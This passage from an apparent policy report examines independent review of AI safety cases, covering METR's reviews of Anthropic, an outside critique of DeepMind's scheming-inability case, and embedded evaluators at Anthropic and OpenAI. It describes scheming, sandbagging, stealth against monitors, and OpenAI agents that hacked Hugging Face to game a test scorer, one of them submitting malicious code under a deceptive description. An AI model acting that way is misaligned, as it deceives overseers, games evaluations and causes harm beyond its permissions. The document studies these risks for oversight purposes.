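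### Anthropic's own reviewers

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote the internal review of the pilot report. Anthropic's Sam Bowman, in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes the reviewers as an independent team that had access to all the same information, checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. The team was separate from the people who wrote the report but was still part of Anthropic, so it resembles the "internal" arrangement in the IEEE standard.

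Two teams therefore reviewed the same report in the same months, one working for the developer and the other independent of it. This is probably the closest thing frontier AI has to a paired test of the two kinds of reviewer.

According to Bowman and colleagues, METR and the internal team both endorsed the assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. In his talk, Bowman adds that the internal team disputed some of the report's framing. METR uncovered the miscommunication about training, which the internal team had missed.

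Anthropic's accounts don't identify any objection that only the internal team raised. They mostly describe the two teams' doubts together, so it is unclear how much the objections overlapped. A full comparison would match the objections in the two reviews one by one and establish who raised each first.

Even a full comparison would not show how much independence affected the reviews, because the two teams did not work separately. Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal review soon after METR started. If both teams criticised the same passage, METR might have found the problem itself or read about it in the draft. If METR did not mention a problem, it might have missed it or decided that the internal reviewers had already dealt with it. Both teams also went through several rounds of revision with the authors, and in 2026 Anthropic again gave METR its internal reviews.

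The two teams probably also differed in their knowledge of Anthropic's systems, the time they spent and their skills, and any of these could explain a difference in their findings. No one has a complete list of the report's flaws either, so a longer list of objections might come from a better reviewer or from one who objects more readily. Anthropic could at least fix the problem of the shared draft by asking METR for its objections before showing it the internal list.

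### Money, publication and access

METR's reviews do not give any payment terms. Bowman describes METR as a nonprofit with "no financial relationship" to Anthropic. If that is right, Anthropic did not pay for the reviews, and METR passes the obvious test of financial independence. But the statement comes from the developer, and it does not cover who funds METR or where its staff have worked. METR also needs Anthropic's cooperation to do more reviews of this kind, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company even if Anthropic does not pay it.

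METR had less editorial independence. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked every review before publication. In the pilot, METR understood informally that Anthropic would look only for confidential information and would not need to approve the conclusions, and Anthropic asked for no changes. In March 2026, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor. It made no changes to the last review.

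In both 2026 reviews, Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It does not seem to have used this power to avoid criticism, since it let METR publish its finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. But METR never disagreed with a headline conclusion, so nobody knows what Anthropic would have done with a review that called one of its models dangerous. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that it was doing the reviews, so people could have noticed if a review never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let Anthropic redact reviews but not block them.

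Anthropic also decided which documents METR reviewed. In the pilot, Anthropic asked METR to comment on the argument and the redactions. METR chose its own questions but depended on Anthropic for most of the answers and had few ways to check them. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers to the checklist, so that more people would have a chance to spot false answers. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately.

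METR managed to interview only one person before it finished the pilot review, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in five relevant employees knew something that contradicted the checklist, an interview with one employee chosen at random would miss it at least 80 per cent of the time. Assuming everyone who knew spoke up, ten such interviews would miss it only about 11 per cent of the time. A single interview is therefore closer to a trial of the method than a check on Anthropic's honesty.

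Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap from earlier models, based partly on an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into training it. METR reported that it saw the estimate and some of the method behind it but could not directly verify the figures. Readers of the outside commentary on the pilot can easily overestimate how much METR verified, because the commentary claims that METR verified the statements that rested on redacted evidence.

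METR was most independent when it used its own measurements. It had separately estimated how long a software task each recent Claude model could handle, so it did not have to rely only on Anthropic's test results.

The cheating that METR found made it more doubtful about the Opus 4.6 report, but its evaluations of the model's abilities made it more willing to accept the conclusion about automated research.

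That last use also made METR, in effect, a co-author of the case for low risk. Anthropic's evidence did not support the claim, so METR supplied some of the missing evidence and then agreed with the claim partly because of what it had added. METR may well have been right, but no independent reviewer checked its part of the case, and some of the results it drew on in 2026 were preliminary or came from evaluations it had not released.

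## An arm's-length review of Google DeepMind's safety case

METR depended on Anthropic for most of the answers it used, whereas another outside group used only published documents when it reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case in April 2026. DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, found important gaps in the argument and concluded that external review is valuable. Many of the gaps are real, but the evidence that the review was valuable is much weaker.

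### The argument and the review team

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025. They argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both basic situational awareness (working out and using facts about its own deployment) and "top human-level" stealth (evading oversight as well as the most skilled people could). Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on eleven tests of awareness and five of stealth, so they concluded that it was almost certainly incapable of such harm.

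The six reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI governance taskforce, the nonprofit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. The team had experience in system safety, machine learning and AI testing, but some had never worked on a safety case. They spent about four person-months on a single round of comments. They had only brief contact with DeepMind, including a clarification from Phuong about the main claim before the project started.

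Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so the group would not settle too early on one person's view. The team then followed Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and examining safety cases. It builds on a notation called CAE (claims, arguments, evidence), in which the author must justify every step from the evidence to the main claim. Reviewers check the logic, weigh the evidence and look for defeaters, then ask whether the author has resolved each one or explained why the remaining risk is acceptable. To counter the authors' confirmation bias, the team followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

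### What DeepMind was claiming

In its diagram of the argument, DeepMind claims that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". In the text, it claims only that the model is "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. Read literally, the diagram's wording also covers other routes to harm and expresses no uncertainty. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, because it expected human oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

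DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case, and had said elsewhere that society should decide the threshold. The reviewers set their own threshold at more than a billion dollars of economic damage, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services used by billions of people. A model with access to Google's software updates could do far more damage than one confined to a research group.

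DeepMind expected the safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not tied this period to anything measurable. Models are more useful when they plan well and understand their situation, so developers want to improve these abilities, but doing so undermines an argument that a model is incapable of scheming.

### Does severe harm take exceptional stealth?

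DeepMind based its stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so an AI under similar oversight should need similar skill. The reviewers found no threat modelling or worked examples to support this argument, and countered it by citing disasters that ordinary controls had failed to prevent.

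The best of these examples is the faulty software update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in 2024. It disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses, even though nobody was hiding anything. An AI with similar access could conceivably send out a harmful update on purpose and let people think it was a mistake.

One such case refutes the statement in DeepMind's diagram that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a scheming model would almost certainly fail, because it doesn't show how often someone could get a harmful change past the controls.

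The reviewers' other examples are weaker. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $460 million through faulty software in 2012, which is below the reviewers' threshold of a billion dollars. Société Générale lost nearly €5 billion in 2008 through a trader who concealed his positions with fictitious trades, so that loss did involve stealth.

The reviewers also argued that a model needs less situational awareness and stealth to cause harm if its surroundings compensate. It may learn where it is running from its instructions, memory and tools, and a series of harmless-looking actions may add up to a harmful one. An employee may also give an AI agent too much access by mistake. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a coding agent changes the settings of a cloud service, a colleague approves the change without seeing the danger, and the service later fails for hospitals and airlines. This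 could happen without stealth or situational awareness. The reviewers judged such scenarios moderately plausible but did not test them.

### What poor test results show

The reviewers weighed the tests by asking how much more likely the results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 per cent of models without dangerous awareness would fail the tests, but so would 70 per cent of models with it. A failure would then multiply the odds that a model lacks dangerous awareness by only about 1.4 (95/70). If only 10 per cent of models with dangerous awareness failed, the factor would be 9.5.

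The reviewers used words rather than numbers for their grades because they thought that numbers would be too subjective and that the tests overlapped. They found "moderate confirmation" that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the two abilities in DeepMind's tests. They found only "weak confirmation" that the model lacked these abilities in real use, which is what matters to a deployment decision.

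Nine of the eleven awareness tests check much the same thing, whether the model notices that it must edit a configuration file to finish its task. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests. A model could also fail the tests because it is bad at using tools or had no chance to build up knowledge over several sessions.

In the stealth tests, the reviewers gave most weight to two tasks, one where the model must cover its tracks and one where it must slip prohibited content past a monitor. They thought two other tasks provided weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35 to 56 per cent of the time, though this may reflect persuasiveness more than stealth.

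### Three counter-cases

The reviewers then combined their objections into three counter-cases, which are arguments that a safety case does not establish its conclusion. They did not try to show that severe harm would occur.

The first objection is that the tests record only behaviour, so they cannot distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The reviewers add that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which nobody knows how to establish by testing behaviour alone. Even if a model behaves safely in 50 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be nearly 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Establishing a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion attempts without a failure. But this objection would defeat any frontier safety case based only on behavioural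 tests, so it is little help in judging the quality of DeepMind's.

The second counter-case is about human oversight. DeepMind did not specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene, or who could shut the model down. Reviewers of AI output get tired, come to trust a system that performs well, and may face more code than they can read. If AI systems help write the monitoring software, a scheming model could attack the oversight itself.

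According to the third counter-case, evidence about a model is not enough without evidence about the organisation that runs it. The reviewers wanted to know how DeepMind controls updates, protects its test software from the model, trains its safety staff, and gives someone the authority to stop a release.

The second and third counter-cases rely partly on gaps in the published paper, and DeepMind may have had some of the missing information internally. METR, by contrast, could ask Anthropic about such gaps. A team without private access can show that a public argument is incomplete, but often can't tell whether the developer has an answer.

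### DeepMind's doubts and the reviewers' new ones

Roughly half of the 20 defeaters the reviewers list are new. They mark ten as doubts that DeepMind had already raised. They count the arbitrary pass mark for the awareness tests as new, but elsewhere they quote DeepMind calling its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

| Subject | Doubts DeepMind had listed | Doubts the reviewers added |
|---|---|---|
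| Main claim | None in the reviewers' list | The diagram claims more than the text and evidence support |
| Human oversight | AI may act faster than people, have more chances to do harm, or work under weaker oversight | DeepMind gives no operational evidence that reviewers and monitors are effective |
| Stealth tests | They may be too hard or too specific; the human results for comparison are few and noisy | They mainly test the model without the tools and software around it |
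| Awareness tests | They may be too hard or too specific | Most test one skill; instructions and memory could supply the awareness |
| Sandbagging | The model may have done badly on purpose | None; the reviewers repeat this doubt in their first counter-case |

Some of the new points came from checking DeepMind's citations. DeepMind cited two works as evidence that experts agree severe harm requires situational awareness. One of them, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also describes failures that do not require situational awareness.

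The reviewers also made a new criticism of how DeepMind handled the doubts already raised. DeepMind had called these doubts important but said its conclusion would hold for the near future, without explaining why the remaining risks were acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, a safety case is incomplete if its author lists a doubt without addressing it.

To fix such gaps, Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state which decision a safety case supports, define the system and its surroundings, keep a log of hazards, and say what would make the case expire. They say developers should also give trusted reviewers controlled access to confidential evidence and, if possible, let them run their own tests. Reviewers should decide where a case is weakest before reading the developer's opinion. Barrett and colleagues also want safety cases used for deployment to list the company as the author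 instead of named employees, partly because people find it uncomfortable to give and receive criticism.

### Was the review valuable?

Barrett and colleagues say their work demonstrates "both the value and the feasibility" of external review. It does demonstrate feasibility, since a small team produced a detailed critique without private access. The value of external review is harder to judge because nobody gave the same safety case to an internal team, or to one experienced engineer for a week, to compare the results.

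The team's account suggests that a shorter review might have found many of the same problems. After their first reading, members had already written down doubts that covered many of the problems that the final report describes, and those with more relevant experience identified more of them. When the team returned to these notes after six weeks of structured review, it found only a few significant points that it had not developed. One was that DeepMind had studied whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to. Barrett and colleagues add that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. Expertise may therefore explain more of the findings than independence or the long structured review.

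The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it as research. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card cites it, but DeepMind's safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers applied the stricter standard for a deployment decision, which would be partly unfair if the safety case was meant as research.

DeepMind's other documents give some support for that choice. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) includes deceptive alignment among the dangerous capabilities that the company tests for. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reuses the safety case's tests on a newer model, but states that it attaches no explicit risk acceptance criteria to them. Outside evaluators had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited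 circumstances, but Google DeepMind judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. By then, DeepMind was using the argument to help explain away a worrying result, though it still called the approach exploratory.

The Gemini 3 Pro report also describes automated and manual checks for sandbagging, which found no examples. DeepMind published that report five months before the review, which does not cite it. The reviewers' complaint about missing checks still applies to the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case, but it no longer described DeepMind's practice when the review came out.

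DeepMind does not appear to have published a response, and Barrett and colleagues report no change resulting from their review. In October 2026 DeepMind became more cautious about a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon. It could not rule out that the model, without mitigations, was approaching a level of stealth and situational awareness at which it might evade human oversight, according to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also contains an assessment of the overall risk of losing control, with separate parts on scope and key assumptions.

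Barrett and colleagues had asked for clearer scope and assumptions, but DeepMind attributes its fuller reporting to the rapid progress of AI and the need for transparency. It could easily have made these changes without the review. There is no evidence so far that the review changed DeepMind's argument, verdict or decisions.

### A reviewer's own method as the standard

The team chose its own questions and did not need DeepMind's confidential material, so DeepMind had much less influence over it than Anthropic had over METR. Its technical independence is less clear. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, created Assurance 2.0 with John Rushby and co-wrote the guidance on CAE. The team found that DeepMind had broken CAE's rules. Bloomfield did not help write DeepMind's case, but he has a professional interest in developers adopting the method.

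Barrett and colleagues defend the method as a systematic way to find problems that affect what a safety case means and whether it is defensible. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, a 2026 follow-up by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, calls the method "rigorous and systematic" and applies it to an imaginary robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. DeepMind had also set out its argument in a CAE diagram, so CAE is a natural standard for checking it.

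Some of the findings depend on that standard. For example, the team criticised DeepMind for arguing that the absence of either awareness or stealth would be enough, partly because CAE guidance discourages arguments of this form. It also objected that DeepMind had attached evidence directly to claims without a step explaining the connection. An engineer who preferred another method might consider these minor faults of presentation, but could accept the team's points about the CrowdStrike example, the overlap between the awareness tests and the misuse of a citation without knowing anything about Assurance 2.0.

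The reviewers read the safety case separately, but all had studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before, so they may also have looked for the same kinds of fault and missed the same ones. A second team could examine the case with STPA, the hazard analysis method that Leveson helped to develop, without seeing the first team's list of objections. Comparing the two teams' lists would show which objections both methods lead to and which ones the first team missed.

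## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, autumn 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access close to an employee's. Such an evaluator could see evidence that the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case never saw, and would have to take the developer's word less often than METR did in its earlier reviews.

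By late November Anthropic had given six METR employees roughly the access it had promised, and OpenAI had signed four narrower agreements. None of these evaluators appears to have published findings under the new terms yet, so outsiders can compare only the terms. Banking and aviation have put reviewers inside companies for much longer, and their record is not very encouraging.

### Two reports on one attack

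OpenAI had already let outsiders in once, for a few days in August, when it asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study how its agents had behaved. The two nonprofits published a joint 91-page report the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
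|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who did the work | OpenAI, with CrowdStrike and other advisers checking key findings | Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR |
| Who paid | OpenAI | METR and Redwood took no payment; OpenAI supplied the computing, worth about $400,000 at list prices |
| Period | From before the attack to the days after it | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
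| Subject | The whole incident and how to prevent another | How the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together |

The two reports mostly answer different questions, so there are few points on which they could contradict each other. The clearest disagreement is between OpenAI's first account of the attack and the account from METR and Redwood. OpenAI had said that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents' most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, though some did want the solutions. The difference matters for prevention because locking away the solutions would stop only agents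 that want them, not agents that want to learn how the scorer works.

METR and Redwood also counted about 700 agents in the attack, where people had previously believed there were one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. The investigation therefore changed the public explanation of the attack, and probably OpenAI's.

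It could not change much beyond that, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to limit what it covered. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the company's plans to prevent a repeat, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Readers who want to know whether the safeguards were adequate can rely only on statements from OpenAI and the advisers it engaged.

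### Six days, 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI first planned to have the investigators on its premises for two days. They made three visits totaling six days, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. They pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts only during the final visit. They had about 1,300 transcripts in the end. To read them all in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to read more than 70 long transcripts a day.

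They handed most of the reading to AI models instead, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken a small part in the attack. Greenblatt later wrote that the results "were often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", in a post quoted by Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Readers discussing the report on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, pointed to an example in a footnote. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking description. The model that summarised this episode did not make the deception clear, and a second model, asked to check, suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

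METR and Redwood saw no sign that either model was lying. But a model that resembles the agents it is investigating may rate the same excuses as reasonable, just as Goel and colleagues found that models give higher marks to models like themselves. Also using a different company's model would have been a simple precaution, though it is unclear whether OpenAI would have allowed it.

The investigators had considerable freedom to publish, at least formally. According to the statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said otherwise. They edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents shaped their judgment calls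 in drafting, editing and redacting.

That is an unusually frank admission. The investigators may well have been right to protect future access, but readers can't tell how much this softened the report, and no rule about redactions would reveal it. The investigators did show some independence, since they corrected OpenAI's account of the motive and listed the limits on their own work. One LessWrong reader therefore went too far in concluding that nobody could call the report independent "in any sense", but was more justified in pointing out that METR and Redwood's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

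### The case for moving in

Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that short visits and tests of finished models come too late. The July attack arose during development, so a test of the final model before release could not have caught it. Some of the worst risks may also come from models that a company uses only internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which nobody can learn by questioning the model.

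Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The argument about timing is still sound, and it also applies to the reviews of Opus 4.6, which METR finished after the model's release.

A day later, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development.

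### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that information and tell the public what follows from it.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. First-tier evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. The third tier, which so far includes only METR, offers similar publication rights and access close to that of employees.

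| | METR | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Faculty, Accenture's AI business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose it | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays | METR takes no pay for risk assessments, though Anthropic has given it access and free use of its models | Unclear | Unclear |
| Access | Six people with company laptops, office space and systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Material for a review of one chapter, on chemical and biological weapons, in the August risk report | Still under discussion; the plans include testing models and attacking their safeguards |
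| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Everything outside the narrow question | Still under discussion |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories, and METR can dispute them publicly | Covered by the need for approval | Still under discussion |
| Who decides on publication | METR | Anthropic must approve | Anthropic reserves a right of approval over evaluators that are new to it |

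METR's own statement about pay is in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

METR has gained a lot since the spring, when Anthropic could still have vetoed its reviews. METR had asked for this change. In the pilot review, it managed to interview only one person. Anthropic now encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch.

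Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the condition on shares more easily than the one on dependence, since all its embedded work takes place in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's laptops and with Anthropic's permission. SecureBio and Faculty are much less embedded than METR. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its review.

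### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November the company named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will monitor training runs and help fix what it finds.

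Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of its terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the other accounts.

| | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose it | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff | OpenAI |
| Who pays | Unclear | METR takes no pay | Transluce takes no pay; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
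| Access | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved employees | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI describes "deep access" to models and systems |
| Exclusions | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | Other training runs, in the first phase | Anything OpenAI declines to add on request | Unclear |
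| Redactions | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Unclear |
| Who decides on publication | Apollo, with restrictions on what employees tell it | METR, after redaction | Transluce, but it can publish nothing about internal-only models | Goodfire plans to publish findings, but OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

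OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the result. The document also printed extracts from OpenAI's contracts, which required assessors to submit their work for approval before publishing it and treated whatever they produced with an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. The new terms are a clear improvement on these for work on released models.

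For unreleased models, the change is much smaller. Transluce will have at least one internal-only model to study, but can't publish any results about it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the model mainly responsible for the July attack was also internal-only. If Transluce found the same tendencies in another such model, it could not tell the public. It would send its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which might or might not act on the finding.

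Goodfire is more like a consultant than a reviewer. Its main audience is the team whose work it examines, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may still make OpenAI's models safer, since people who help debug a training run can fix problems immediately. But under this report's definitions, someone who helps build a system is not independent when judging it.

### How far a casual remark could travel

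The two companies' rules on conversations with staff differ more than their rules on documents. An engineer might, for example, mention over lunch that a monitor for bad behaviour was switched off for a week in the spring.

At Anthropic, a METR evaluator could hear this from anyone willing to talk, look for confirmation in the company's systems, and publish it. Anthropic could require a redaction only if the detail fell into one of the agreed categories, and METR could then publicly disagree.

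At OpenAI, an Apollo evaluator would first need to know whether the engineer was on the approved list. If not, the evaluator would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo could publish the fact only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

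OpenAI's rule has a purpose, since people misremember things and a company can reasonably object to a published report based on lunchtime gossip. But the rule also lets the company learn which employee has something to say, and the employee knows this.

### The dispute over publication

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. One of these sources said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on.

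Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI replied that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose any major redactions.

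Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but its account and Anthropic's can both be right, because Anthropic still controls publication under its first tier but not under its third. The talks were under way when Reuters made its enquiries, so outsiders cannot tell whether those enquiries affected the terms METR got.

The companies worried most that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A watcher would probably discourage employees from speaking freely. A ban on working at two companies at once would protect secrets better but make it harder for one person to notice that both had made the same mistake.

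Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles, published on 22 September, include time to fix findings before an assessor publishes them. This is ordinary good practice for a security hole. If an assessor finds that a model tends to deceive people, a delay could also mean that readers learn of the problem only after the company has released the model.

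More than 200 researchers signed a public letter with different priorities. They wanted evaluators to control their findings, have broad access, and be protected from retaliation.

### Does OpenAI's programme keep Altman's promise?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow access. She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report by NPR. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

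The critics are right about Altman's pledge. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention the pledge.

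Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme and also make clear that it falls short of the pledge. This is more reasonable than the view of Mother Jones, which argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what is investigated. That standard would rule out nearly all the reviews of frontier AI so far, including useful ones. Mother Jones also has a conflict of interest, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but anyone can check the terms it quotes in the evaluators' announcements. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, so readers will at least be able to see some of the gaps.

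### Three dismissals

OpenAI had also dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Two of the three link their dismissal to their contact with evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. All three have said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators, and Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise".

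Outsiders have no good way to tell who is right about why Korbak lost his job. Dealing with evaluators was part of the job, so having dealt with them before he lost it does not show that the two are connected.

The dismissals may matter to evaluators even if OpenAI is right. An embedded evaluator relies on employees to mention things that no document records, and employees who suspect that a colleague was dismissed for doing so will mention less. In the earlier example about METR's pilot review, ten interviews would miss a fact known to one in five employees about 11 per cent of the time. If only half of those who knew the fact were willing to mention it, that would rise to about 35 per cent.

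### METR's November report on Anthropic

METR published a major study of Anthropic on 5 November, but Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The study still gives some idea of what deep access and redaction look like in practice.

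METR analysed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, and attributed much of the increase to AI. The uncertainty range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's team disagreed about parts of the estimate.

This is better evidence of METR's judgment than its agreement with three risk reports that few people expected to be wrong. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's researchers had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the internal data apparently changed their minds. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had also investigated the Hugging Face attack, went further. After reading the report and Anthropic's safety policy, it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed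 the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Anthropic let METR publish this result shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, when a company might be expected to avoid bad publicity. But Anthropic may not have seen the result as bad news. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast. The report does not show what Anthropic would do about a damaging finding that it rejected.

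METR said that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted, and Mowshowitz reports that these included its analysis of possible bottlenecks. How long the acceleration lasts depends partly on those bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't check one of the most important steps towards METR's conclusion, just as they can't check the private answers that led METR to withdraw objections in the spring. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR has promised to describe the scope, access and limitations of its embedded work in its report on that work.

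### Examiners who worked inside banks

Anthropic compared METR's position to that of the permanent inspectors regulators place in the largest banks. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had such inspectors at big Wall Street banks before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, to study why its supervision had not worked better.

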